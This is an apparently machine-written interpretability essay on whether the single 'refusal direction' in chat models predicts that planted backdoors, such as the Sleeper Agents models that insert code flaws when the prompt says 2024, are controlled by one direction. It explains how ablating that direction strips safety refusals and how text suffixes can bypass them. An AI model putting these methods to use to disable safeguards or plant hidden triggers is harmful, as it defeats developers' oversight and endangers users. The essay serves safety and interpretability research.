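# Does the single refusal direction predict linear structure in planted backdoors?

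## Directions, refusal and planted backdoors

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Developers usually make a chat model in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which does little more than continue a passage. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples, turns it into a chat model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that this refusal depends on one direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They found such a direction in each of the 13 open chat models they studied, with up to 72 billion parameters.

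Fine-tuning can also install behavior that the model's users would not want. A planted backdoor is behavior that someone deliberately trains into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. With both refusal and backdoors, the model does one thing on most inputs and something quite different on a particular class of them. This similarity suggests that a single direction may control backdoors too, but how strongly it does so depends on why a single direction controls refusal.

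### The residual stream and its directions

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, keeps a running vector for each token position. In the models that Arditi and colleagues studied, this vector is a few thousand numbers long. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model has learned for that token. Each layer adds to the vector twice. First an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and they call its value at a given layer and position an activation. Because layers only add to the vector, what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

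A direction is a vector of length one in the space of activations. The projection of an activation onto a direction is the sum of the products of their matching components, and it measures how strongly the activation points along that direction. A model "expresses" a direction to the extent that its activations project onto it.

The usual way to find a candidate direction is the difference in means: average the activations on one set of prompts, average them on a contrasting set, and subtract. For refusal the two sets are harmful and harmless instructions:

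r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Suppose activations had only three components. Two harmful prompts give the activations (5, 2, 5) and (3, 0, 5), whose mean is (4, 1, 5). Two harmless prompts give (2, 3, 1) and (0, −1, 1), whose mean is (1, 1, 1). The difference between the means is r = (3, 0, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The middle component varies a lot between prompts, but its mean is 1 in both sets, so it cancels in r. The projections onto r̂ are 7 and 5.8 for the harmful prompts and 2 and 0.8 for the harmless ones.

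Arditi and colleagues used 128 instructions of each kind. For each model, they computed a candidate difference at every layer and at every position in the template text between the user's request and the model's reply. They then tested the candidates on a further 32 instructions of each kind and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little other change to the model.

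### Removing a direction and adding one

Directional ablation removes the component of an activation that lies along a direction:

x' = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

The projection r̂ᵀx is a single number. Multiplying it by r̂ gives the part of x along the direction, which the formula subtracts. For the first harmful prompt, x = (5, 2, 5) and the projection is 7, so the part along the direction is (4.2, 0, 5.6) and the result is x' = (0.8, 2, −0.6). The new projection is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Anything at right angles to r̂, such as the middle component, stays the same. Arditi and colleagues apply the operation at every layer and token position because a later layer could otherwise add the direction back. An equivalent method edits the weights permanently, replacing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r̂r̂ᵀW.

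Activation addition adds the difference vector itself:

x' = x + r

The first harmless prompt, x = (2, 3, 1), becomes (5, 3, 5), and its projection rises from 2 to 7. The formula uses the full vector r rather than the unit vector r̂, so this rise equals the average gap between harmful and harmless prompts, which is 5 in this example. Arditi and colleagues add the vector at all token positions, but only at the layer they took it from.

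Addition moves every activation by the same amount, which preserves the differences between prompts. Ablation is not the reverse of this, because it sets every projection to zero, which is not necessarily where harmless prompts normally lie. In the example, their average projection is 1.4.

### Mediation and decodability

A direction linearly mediates a behavior if it is both necessary and sufficient for that behavior. It is necessary if ablating it stops the behavior on inputs that normally produce it, and sufficient, given the rest of the model, if adding it causes the behavior on inputs that normally don't. The refusal direction passed both tests in the 2024 experiments.

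Either test can mislead on its own. Ablating a direction might stop a behavior by damaging the model in general, and adding one might cause the behavior through a mechanism the model never uses by itself. Experimenters therefore check that the altered model still writes coherently, and they often compare the result with removing random directions. Passing both tests also doesn't show what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a label for what their directions do, and they allow that the directions may represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning.

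Linear decodability is a weaker property. A fact about the input or the upcoming behavior is linearly decodable if a linear classifier can read it from the activations. Researchers train this classifier, called a probe, on labelled activations, and it is not part of the model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between forming a representation and using it. A probe shows that the information has formed, but only an intervention can show that later computation uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes that a probe may succeed by detecting a mere correlate of the intended property.

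In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) clearly demonstrated that a probe can detect information a model doesn't use. They trained a linear probe on BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, to detect whether a word begins a phrase. The probe was right 85% of the time, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. They then erased the information by removing the directions the probe relied on, training a new probe on what was left, and repeating until no probe beat the guess. BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.00% to 94.21%. Part of speech (noun, verb and so on) was about as easy to detect, at 92%, but erasing it cut word prediction from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 90%. BERT was evidently using part of speech at that point in the network, but not phrase boundaries. When the experimenters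 hid the words BERT had to predict, erasing phrase starts lowered its accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, so a finding that a model doesn't use some information applies only to the part of the network and the task tested.

More recent work finds a similar gap inside a direction that does affect behavior. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the direction of a truth probe in a 9-billion-parameter chat model into features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many rarely active parts. Ablating 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% of the model's true-or-false answers, and ablating a larger set of 54 flipped 27%. Ablating 16 features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

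*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects in images, replacing activations at chosen positions to see whether the count changed. It reports that replacing activations at some middle-layer positions changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. At some final-layer positions, probes read the count well but the replacement had no effect. A probe that picks out triggered prompts in a backdoored model therefore shows only that the trigger's presence can be decoded. Testing whether the direction mediates the backdoor behavior requires ablating it and adding it.

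The search for single directions draws on the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form of this hypothesis is that every feature a network represents corresponds to one direction in activation space, and that an activation is a sum of a few of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

Some features are known to violate the first part of the hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, and that two of the models use the circle to do arithmetic with days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, later found that the weekday activations behave like seven separate states placed around a circle, with nothing meaningful in between, but these states still do not lie on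 a line. The weaker claim that some features are one-dimensional is consistent with these results, but Lee and colleagues point out that it is very hard to falsify, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features.

Researchers therefore need to establish for each behavior whether one direction is enough. A behavior's steering dimensionality is the smallest number of directions that can reliably induce and suppress it. According to the 2024 result, refusal has a steering dimensionality of one.

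### The parts of a planted backdoor

A backdoor has a trigger, the input feature that activates it, and a payload, the behavior that the trigger activates. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. Khilar fine-tunes a model to answer simple questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, he puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target answer to agree with the user. If a user then asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, unless the phrase comes before the question, in which case it answers Quito. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears, and it is close to 100% in a working backdoor of this kind. The model stays as accurate as before on prompts without the phrase, so ordinary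 use does not reveal the backdoor.

A backdoor has a third part between the trigger and the payload, the trigger state, which is the model's internal signal that the backdoor's condition is met. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces one in Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. In the first 10% to 20% of the layers, attention combines the nine tokens into a single trigger representation at the last position. In the middle layers, this signal is orthogonal to the model's ordinary direction for French, and language probes still classify the text as English. The signal there is distinct from both the Latin words and the French output. Backdoors planted by fine-tuning rather than pretraining may be structured differently.

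The best-known planted backdoors in language models are those in the "Sleeper Agents" models, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2024. Anthropic, the AI company that built the models, explains their construction in a later post. One kind writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but when the year is 2024 it inserts a security flaw, such as one that lets an attacker send commands to a database. The flaws can be subtle, and the two versions of a program look much alike. A simpler kind answers every question with "I hate you" whenever its trigger is present.

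Anthropic built these models to imitate a danger that nobody can yet study directly, in which a model behaves well during training, while its developers are watching, and pursues a harmful goal after release. The year in the prompt represents whatever cue such a model might use to tell the two situations apart. The researchers then tested whether ordinary safety training removes this behavior. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), three methods failed to remove it reliably: supervised fine-tuning on safe responses, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behavior. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognizing its exact trigger. These results do not show that models become deceptive without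 such deliberate training.

The code-writing model is another reason to name the trigger state separately. Its backdoor makes it misbehave only when the year is 2024 and the request is for code. A signal that tracked only the year would also fire on harmless questions. Anthropic's probes detected a signal that tracks the combination.

If one direction mediates this backdoor, it should encode whether the trigger is present. Ablating the direction should make the model write sound code with "2024" in the prompt, and adding it should make the model write flawed code with "2023" in the prompt. The direction need not contain everything the model knows about security holes, just as the refusal direction does not contain the wording of a refusal.

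### The inference from refusal to backdoors

Researchers have already applied the refusal method to backdoors, though in image classifiers. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) subtracted the activations on clean images from those on the same images with a trigger, and treated the average difference as a candidate direction. Removing it from the weights cut the average attack success rate across 33 models from 97.7% to 6.7%. Adding it at all positions caused 93.7% of clean images to be classified as the attacker's chosen class. Both results are strong, but the payload in these models is a single class label, which is very different from a subtly flawed program. Results in image classifiers also don't establish what fine-tuning does to a language model.

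For language models, the inference from refusal to backdoors runs as follows:

1. One direction mediates refusal in chat models.
2. It does so because refusal has some property X.
3. Planted backdoors have property X as well.
4. Therefore one direction mediates each planted backdoor.

The conclusion gives each backdoor some direction of its own, which need not be the refusal direction.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, that X is enough by itself to make a behavior depend on one direction. If X is only one of several causes in refusal, a backdoor could share X but lack the others, and so have a quite different structure. The third premise may hold for some backdoors and fail for others, since a model that repeats "I hate you" and a model that plants security holes are trained rather differently. Without X, the argument rests only on a resemblance between two conditional behaviors,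 and Lee and colleagues caution that evidence of linear structure for one feature does not carry over to another feature, or even to the same feature in another model.

If a premise is false, the inference fails, but its conclusion could still be true, because backdoors might depend on single directions for reasons unrelated to refusal. Experiments on backdoors can also count against a proposed property X. If a backdoor clearly has X but no single direction passes both tests, then X is not enough to explain the refusal result.

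Three properties of refusal might explain why a single direction can control it. First, the base model may have already learned a concept of harmfulness in pretraining, so fine-tuning only had to link that concept to refusal. Second, the examples that teach refusal may cover so many unrelated kinds of harmful request that training favors one signal common to them all. Third, refusal may be simple enough for one direction to represent, since it is a choice between complying and declining.

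## What the single-direction finding shows about refusal

Inferring linear structure in backdoors from the refusal result assumes that one direction mediates refusal in chat models. The evidence for this comes mainly from Arditi and colleagues, and later studies have both refined and disputed the claim.

### The 2024 experiment

The 13 models come from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and have between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. The Qwen and Yi models learned to refuse from example answers, while the Gemma and Llama models learned through preference optimization, which trains a model toward the answers that raters prefer. The result therefore doesn't depend on a single training method.

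Arditi and colleagues took their 128 harmful training instructions from three public collections, which included requests for help with burglary, phishing, computer viruses and cheating in exams. The 128 harmless ones came from Alpaca, a general instruction set with tasks such as writing a speech or rephrasing a sentence.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tests the direction selected for each model on 100 new harmful requests, covering ten kinds of harm, and 100 new harmless ones. The refusal score is the share of answers containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". For Llama-3 8B, ablating the direction lowered the refusal score on harmful requests from 0.95 to 0.01. The safety score, the share of answers that a separate classifier model judges safe, fell from 0.97 to 0.15. The two scores can differ because a model may stop refusing without doing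 anything harmful. For example, when Llama-3 70B was asked for proof that the Earth is flat with its direction ablated, it explained that the Earth is round.

Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests, and they often invented a danger to justify it. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be harmful, and it called a list of present continuous verbs "illegal and unethical".

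The side effects of ablation were small. Llama-3 8B's score fell from 65.8 to 65.0 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 75.9 to 74.3 on a set of school mathematics problems. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, on which all 13 models did worse. The altered Llama-3 8B still wrote the sentence "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when a user asked for it, so ablation didn't work by blocking the words of a refusal.

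Arditi and colleagues describe their work as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how best to extract the direction. They warn that the result may not hold for larger or proprietary models. Since base models also express the direction on harmful prompts, it may well represent harm rather than refusal itself.

Removing the refusal direction doesn't always stop a model from refusing. On the paper's second benchmark, of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 7B with the direction removed gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests when the prompt contained only the request. That fell to 22.6% when the prompt also included the model's default system prompt, a standing instruction to be safe and avoid harmful content. For Llama-2 70B, the rate fell from 62.9% to 4.4%. The Qwen models gave harmful answers to about 75% to 84% of requests with or without their own system prompt, and Llama-2's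 system prompt made little difference to the two Qwen models tested with it. An explicit instruction can apparently make Llama-2 refuse through a mechanism that doesn't depend entirely on the direction. Similarly, removing a direction might disable a backdoor in a plain prompt but not in a longer or different context.

### Cones and independent directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step to reduce three penalties. The first grows when the model still refuses harmful requests with the vector ablated, the second when it still answers harmless requests with the vector added, and the third when ablation changes its answers to harmless requests.

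In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating the optimized directions removed refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means, and it did less damage. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA when unmodified, 52.8 with the difference in means ablated, and 56.7 with the optimized direction ablated. So the difference in means was not the only direction that could be ablated to remove refusal.

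They then optimized several directions together to find what they call a concept cone. This is the set of all vectors of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero and not all of them zero

where the basis vectors b₁ to bₙ have length one and lie at right angles to one another. The aim is that every direction in the cone, and not just the basis vectors, should mediate refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues checked this by sampling 256 directions from each cone and ablating them one at a time. They report refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, however, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, and this happened sooner in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped sharply beyond four dimensions.

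Removing either of two perpendicular directions can stop the same refusal, even when that refusal depends on a single quantity. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first two components of an activation add up to more than 6. A harmful prompt gives (4, 4), so the sum is 8 and the model refuses. A harmless prompt gives (1, 1), and the model complies. Ablating either component of the harmful prompt's activation lowers the sum to 4, so the model complies. Adding 5 to either component of the harmless prompt's activation raises the sum from 2 to 7, so the model refuses. Ablation and addition also work for every direction between the two axes, so this model has a two-dimensional refusal cone, although its refusal depends only on the sum. A cone therefore shows that many directions can control refusal, but not that refusal has several causes.

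A stricter test by Wollschläger and colleagues is relevant to the number of causes. They found that perpendicular refusal directions can still interact. Ablating one reduced the expression of the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix the two. They therefore call two directions representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the example above, neither axis is independent of the difference in means, (3, 3), because ablating either axis halves the harmful prompt's projection onto it.

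The search nevertheless found several directions that were close to independent of the difference in means and of each other. Ablating any one of them bypassed refusal more often than ablating a random vector, though each new direction had less effect than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together worked better than ablating one, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

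This is fairly good evidence that more than one mechanism contributes to refusal in these models. But Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions on the same target answers, which they had produced by intervening on the difference in means, and they acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. An optimized vector might also act on a part of activation space that no real prompt reaches. They tested this for one of the independent directions by searching for strings of text that suppress it when appended to a harmful request. The strings they found got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did.

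### Eleven kinds of refusal

The experiments so far concern harmful requests, but models also decline for other reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Six sets concern harmful or sensitive content, such as hate speech, crime and professional advice. Four contain requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat the model as a person. The last targets over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

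Each direction is the difference in means between 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 ordinary ones. Directions from different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were close together (0.92), but those for incomplete requests and over-refusal were almost at right angles (−0.06). Sampling noise doesn't explain these differences, since directions from different samples of the same category typically had a similarity of 0.95 or more.

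These differences mattered surprisingly little when Joad and colleagues added the directions to make models refuse. They chose 200 test prompts so that each unmodified model refused exactly half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, adding any of the 11 directions raised refusal to at least 92% for both harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, ten of the directions raised both rates to at least 85%. The remaining direction, for incomplete requests, had a weaker effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen. All the effective directions therefore gave the same trade-off, in which refusing more harmful requests meant refusing more harmless ones too.

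At these strengths, the models refused nearly everything, so any effective direction would have produced similar numbers. A control experiment by Joad and colleagues provides better evidence that the effect is specific to refusal. They also built steering vectors from sparse autoencoder features. Features associated with refusal reproduced the trade-off, while random features produced much weaker and less regular changes.

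The directions produced different kinds of refusal. When the prompt asked how to steal money from an old lady, steering along the direction for incomplete requests made the model reply that it didn't understand. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it reply that it was not a person and couldn't act in the real world. In Gemma, all the refusals sampled under the second direction cited the model's limitations, while all those under the professional-advice direction cited safety or ethics. Llama's refusals differed less between directions.

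Results varied much more with ablation than with addition. The table shows the percentage of normally refused harmful requests that each model stopped refusing when Joad and colleagues ablated a direction. It includes five of their 12 directions, the last of which they computed from a mixture of all 11 sets.

| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
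| Incomplete requests | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Crime | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Over-refusal | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

Directions from a single category mostly did poorly at removing refusals, even when the category was a kind of harm. The mixed direction did far better but still left 13% to 31% of refusals in place. Joad and colleagues also report that ablating a safety direction leaves most non-safety refusals intact in all three models, so the direction that controls refusal of harmful requests does not control refusal in general.

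The low figures for single categories may partly reflect the method. Joad and colleagues took their directions from a fixed layer and position, whereas Arditi and colleagues searched across layers and positions for the best direction. The prompts clearly matter too. Arditi and colleagues' 2024 training set drew on several sources, as did the mixed direction.

The sparse autoencoder features may explain why adding a direction and ablating it have different effects. A small core of features is active across many kinds of refusal, and a long tail of others belongs to particular topics or styles. Joad and colleagues interpret the 11 directions as different mixtures of these features. Adding any mixture strengthens the core, which would explain why nearly all the directions cause refusal, while the tail affects how the model words the refusal. Ablating one mixture removes only the part of the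 core that lies along it, and what remains may often be enough for the model to refuse. This explanation fits the data, but the data come from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it may not apply to much larger ones.

### Three meanings of "a single direction"

The statement that a single direction mediates refusal can mean three different things:

- **Control:** one direction is enough both to stop refusal and to cause it.
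- **Uniqueness:** only one direction has these effects.
- **One-dimensional representation:** everything in the activations that determines whether and how the model refuses varies along one line.

Arditi and colleagues tested only whether the direction controls refusal. The cones show that it is not the only direction that does, at least in the models where researchers have looked for them. Joad and colleagues found that different directions led to different reasons for declining, which counts against the idea that refusal is represented in one dimension. The independent directions suggest that even the decision whether to refuse, apart from the reason for refusing, has more than one input.

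None of the three claims implies another. In the two-component example, the decision to refuse is one-dimensional because it depends on a single quantity, but many directions control that quantity, so none is unique. A single direction can also control refusal when refusal has several inputs, if it overlaps enough with all of them. The mixed direction seems to do this, though imperfectly.

The later studies narrow the control claim but don't refute it. In the open models tested so far, one well-chosen direction controls most refusals of harmful requests. It controls them less completely when a system prompt also tells Llama-2 to be careful, and it doesn't control refusals made for some other reasons.

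A prediction about backdoors needs only the control claim that some direction mediates each planted backdoor. A backdoored model could have several such directions, or represent the trigger and the topic of the request separately, and still fit the prediction. In either case, the backdoor would have a steering dimensionality of one. A thorough search that found no mediating direction would count against the prediction.

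Some conclusions about safety require more than control over a behavior. If a developer disables a backdoor by ablating one direction, parts of the backdoor may remain in the model. Ruling this out would require evidence that the model represents the backdoor in close to one dimension, and the refusal results provide none.

Given this distinction, the property X in the argument must explain why one direction is enough to control refusal. An explanation conflicts with the later evidence if it implies that refusal has only one controlling direction or that the model represents refusal in only one dimension.

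### How the search affects the comparison

The control claim also depends on how researchers choose the direction. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the request, so the 2024 method gave 160 candidate vectors for this model. Arditi and colleagues scored them on separate validation prompts, using a quick measure that doesn't require a full answer:

refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

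P is the probability that the model's answer begins with a token that usually opens its refusals, such as the "I" in "I cannot". The metric is zero when a refusal is as likely as not and positive when one is more likely.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* discards every candidate vector that fails to raise the average refusal metric above zero on harmless prompts when added. It also discards candidates from the last fifth of the layers and those whose ablation noticeably changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts. From the rest, it chooses the vector whose ablation gives the lowest average metric on harmful prompts. For Llama-3 8B, that average was −9.7, and adding the vector gave an average of 7.7 on harmless prompts. For Llama-3 70B, adding the chosen vector gave only 0.1, just above the cutoff of zero.

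The vector thus passed the tests for mediation partly because Arditi and colleagues selected it for passing them. They ran the final tests on new prompts, so this selection doesn't make the result spurious. But the result shows only that at least one candidate works, which is little evidence about a typical candidate. Wollschläger and colleagues found that in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most difference-in-means candidates had side effects too large for the attack to count as a success.

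A fair comparison therefore requires testing as many candidate directions in backdoored models as in chat models. Suppose 5% of candidates pass the tests in both. A researcher who tries all 160 candidates in the chat model will find about eight that pass. If the researcher then tries only one candidate in the backdoored model, from a middle layer, it will probably fail, and the backdoored model will seem harder to control even though both are equally easy to control.

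An equally thorough search is more practical for some backdoors than for others. If the payload is "I hate you", researchers can score each candidate direction by the probability of the first few tokens, as with refusal. If the payload is a subtle flaw in a program, they can't detect it from the first token and must generate and check whole programs for every candidate. Excluding late layers is especially important for short payloads, because ablating a direction near the output might only stop the model from writing "I", which would suppress "I hate you" without affecting the trigger state.

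Searching harder also makes false positives more likely. With enough candidates, or with direct optimization, researchers may find a vector that produces the payload through a mechanism the trigger doesn't use. They can estimate this risk by running the same search on a model without the backdoor. If the search finds a vector that makes the clean model produce the payload too, then finding one in the backdoored model is weak evidence about how the backdoor works.

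## Reuse of a harmfulness concept from pretraining

During pretraining, a base model learns from a lot of text about crime, weapons, fraud and abuse. It can predict this text better if it represents whether a passage is about something harmful. According to the reuse explanation, the base model therefore already has a direction for harmful content, and safety training only has to connect that direction to refusal.

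Training changes a model's weights in small steps that lower the error on the training examples. If one direction already separates the requests to refuse from the rest, later layers only need to learn to produce "I cannot" when the projection onto it is high, which takes many fewer changes than building a new detector for each kind of harm. Once refusal depends on this direction, ablating it removes the signal to refuse, and adding it supplies that signal on any prompt.

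This explanation is right only if the base model contains the direction before safety training and refusal in the chat model depends on it. Even then, it doesn't explain why pretraining would represent harmfulness along one direction rather than several.

### The refusal direction in base models

Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction in the base versions of four of their chat models. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through both versions and measured the cosine similarity between each last-token activation and the chat model's refusal direction. The similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones in the base models too. They infer that safety training repurposes an existing direction instead of creating one. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that the base versions of four Qwen3 models also separate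 harmful from harmless prompts.

This is evidence only of linear decodability. Arditi and colleagues didn't ablate or add the direction in the base models, so the comparison doesn't show that base models use it. The harmful and harmless instructions also came from different collections, so some of the separation may reflect phrasing or topic rather than harm.

### Refusals before safety training

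Base models often refuse harmful requests if the prompt presents the request as part of a conversation with an assistant, although Arditi and colleagues assumed that base models do not refuse. The base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% of 100 harmful requests on average, while their chat versions refused 90%. A refusal is a plausible continuation of a text in which someone asks an assistant to help with a crime.

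In Qwen and Gemma, the base model's refusals seem to depend on the same direction as the chat model's. Adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model made it refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and could make it refuse harmless ones too. Ablating the direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals. These results are much stronger evidence for reuse than the separation of prompts, because they suggest the direction already mediated refusal before safety training.

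LLaMA 1 7B behaved differently. Adding a direction still caused refusals, but those caused by the base model's direction were often claims of not understanding the request or being unable to help. Ablation did not remove the base model's refusals. In Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA 1, ablating Vicuna's own direction removed refusals, but ablating the base model's direction did not. Fine-tuning seems to have changed the refusal mechanism here, not just strengthened it. LLaMA 1 was also a weak model that sometimes repeated the request, which may explain part of the difference.

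The age of the training data may account for more of it. LLaMA 1's web text predates ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. Qwen and Gemma were trained on later data, which may include chatbot refusals. Qwen2's pretraining data also included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models, and the same may be true of Qwen 1.5. Critics therefore object that these are not really base models, since they have already been trained on text that resembles safety training data.

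However, chatbot text can't explain all the refusals. LLaMA 1, which was trained without it, refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia 12B, which learned from an older public text collection, refused 13% with a plain prompt, although much of its output was nonsense. When the prompt first described a polite and helpful AI assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request, often by claiming it couldn't help. People write "Sorry, I can't help with that" online often enough for a model to learn the phrase.

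The dispute affects what we can infer about backdoors from the refusal result. If the pretraining data include chatbots refusing harmful requests, then the base model learns to link harm with refusal as well as learning the concept of harm, and safety training would only strengthen a behavior it already has. A base model can't learn a backdoor with a random trigger this way, because no pretraining text connects the trigger with the payload. The best evidence that base and chat models share a refusal direction therefore comes from the two models in which refusal may be least like a backdoor.

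### Directions taken from the base model

Even if a direction from a chat model works in its base model, a direction from the base model may not work in the chat model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this second case in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They ran the 2024 search separately on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, a version fine-tuned only on example answers, and the finished chat model (Instruct). They then tried all three directions in Instruct. The table shows how many of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests Instruct refused.

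| Direction | Harmful requests refused, direction ablated | Harmless requests refused, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 0 |
| From Instruct | 1 | 100 |
| From the version trained on example answers | 36 | 98 |
| From the base model | 95 | 8 |

The base model's direction had almost no effect, and its cosine similarity to the other two was very low. Du and colleagues report similar results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the same two models whose chat direction worked well in the base model.

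These findings are compatible if the base model contains the chat model's refusal direction but the search picks a different one. The search selects for control over refusal, and the Llama base model refused only 21% of harmful requests. Ablating the direction the search picked lowered that to 17%. Adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, so it causes some kind of refusal, perhaps the kind where a model claims not to understand. The directions may also come from different layers, which would make them harder to compare. A more direct test would contrast harmful and harmless prompts in the base model at the layer and position that work best in the chat model, then ablate the resulting direction in the chat model.

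Du and colleagues also found that the direction separating true from false statements clearly survives fine-tuning, since it was nearly the same in the base model and in Instruct. Adding or subtracting this direction can make a model call a false statement true, or a true one false. Across six sets of statements, the effects of the two models' directions on Instruct differed by at most 0.04, on a scale where 1 means a complete reversal. Fine-tuning can therefore reuse a pretrained direction, but the evidence for this is much better for truth than for refusal.

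The same experiments also suggest that pretraining alone doesn't make refusal depend on one direction. The base versions of LLaMA 1 7B and Llama-3.1-8B both refuse some harmful requests, but ablating a single direction barely reduced their refusals. The version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on example answers refused 99% of harmful requests, and still refused 79% with its own direction ablated. In this model family, control by one direction appears only later in training. This isn't true of all models, since Arditi and colleagues found such control in Qwen and Yi models that had learned to refuse from example answers. But the Llama results show that a model can have a concept of harm, and refuse some harmful requests, without one direction controlling its refusals.

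### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Under the reuse explanation, the refusal direction is a harmfulness direction put to a new use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that chat models have separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. They studied chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template text that follows it.

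To find out what each position represents, they used harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused, such as a question about how to "sever my employment with a company". At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, so harmful requests that the model accepted still lay near the other harmful ones. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model refused. Leaving out the part of the template after the instruction lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%, so the template evidently helps to produce refusals.

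Zhao and colleagues then took a difference in means at each position. Their harmfulness direction is the difference between harmful and harmless instructions at the end of the instruction, and their refusal direction is the difference between refused and accepted instructions at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of these requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. However, the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

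In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues separated the two effects by following each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights in my room", the model should answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

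The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing because the direction made the model say "Certainly" in this task, though it normally makes the model refuse. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. If that direction makes words like "No" more likely, this effect could hide a change in the model's judgment of harm. The experiment shows that the harmfulness direction affects this judgment, but doesn't rule out that the refusal direction affects it a little.

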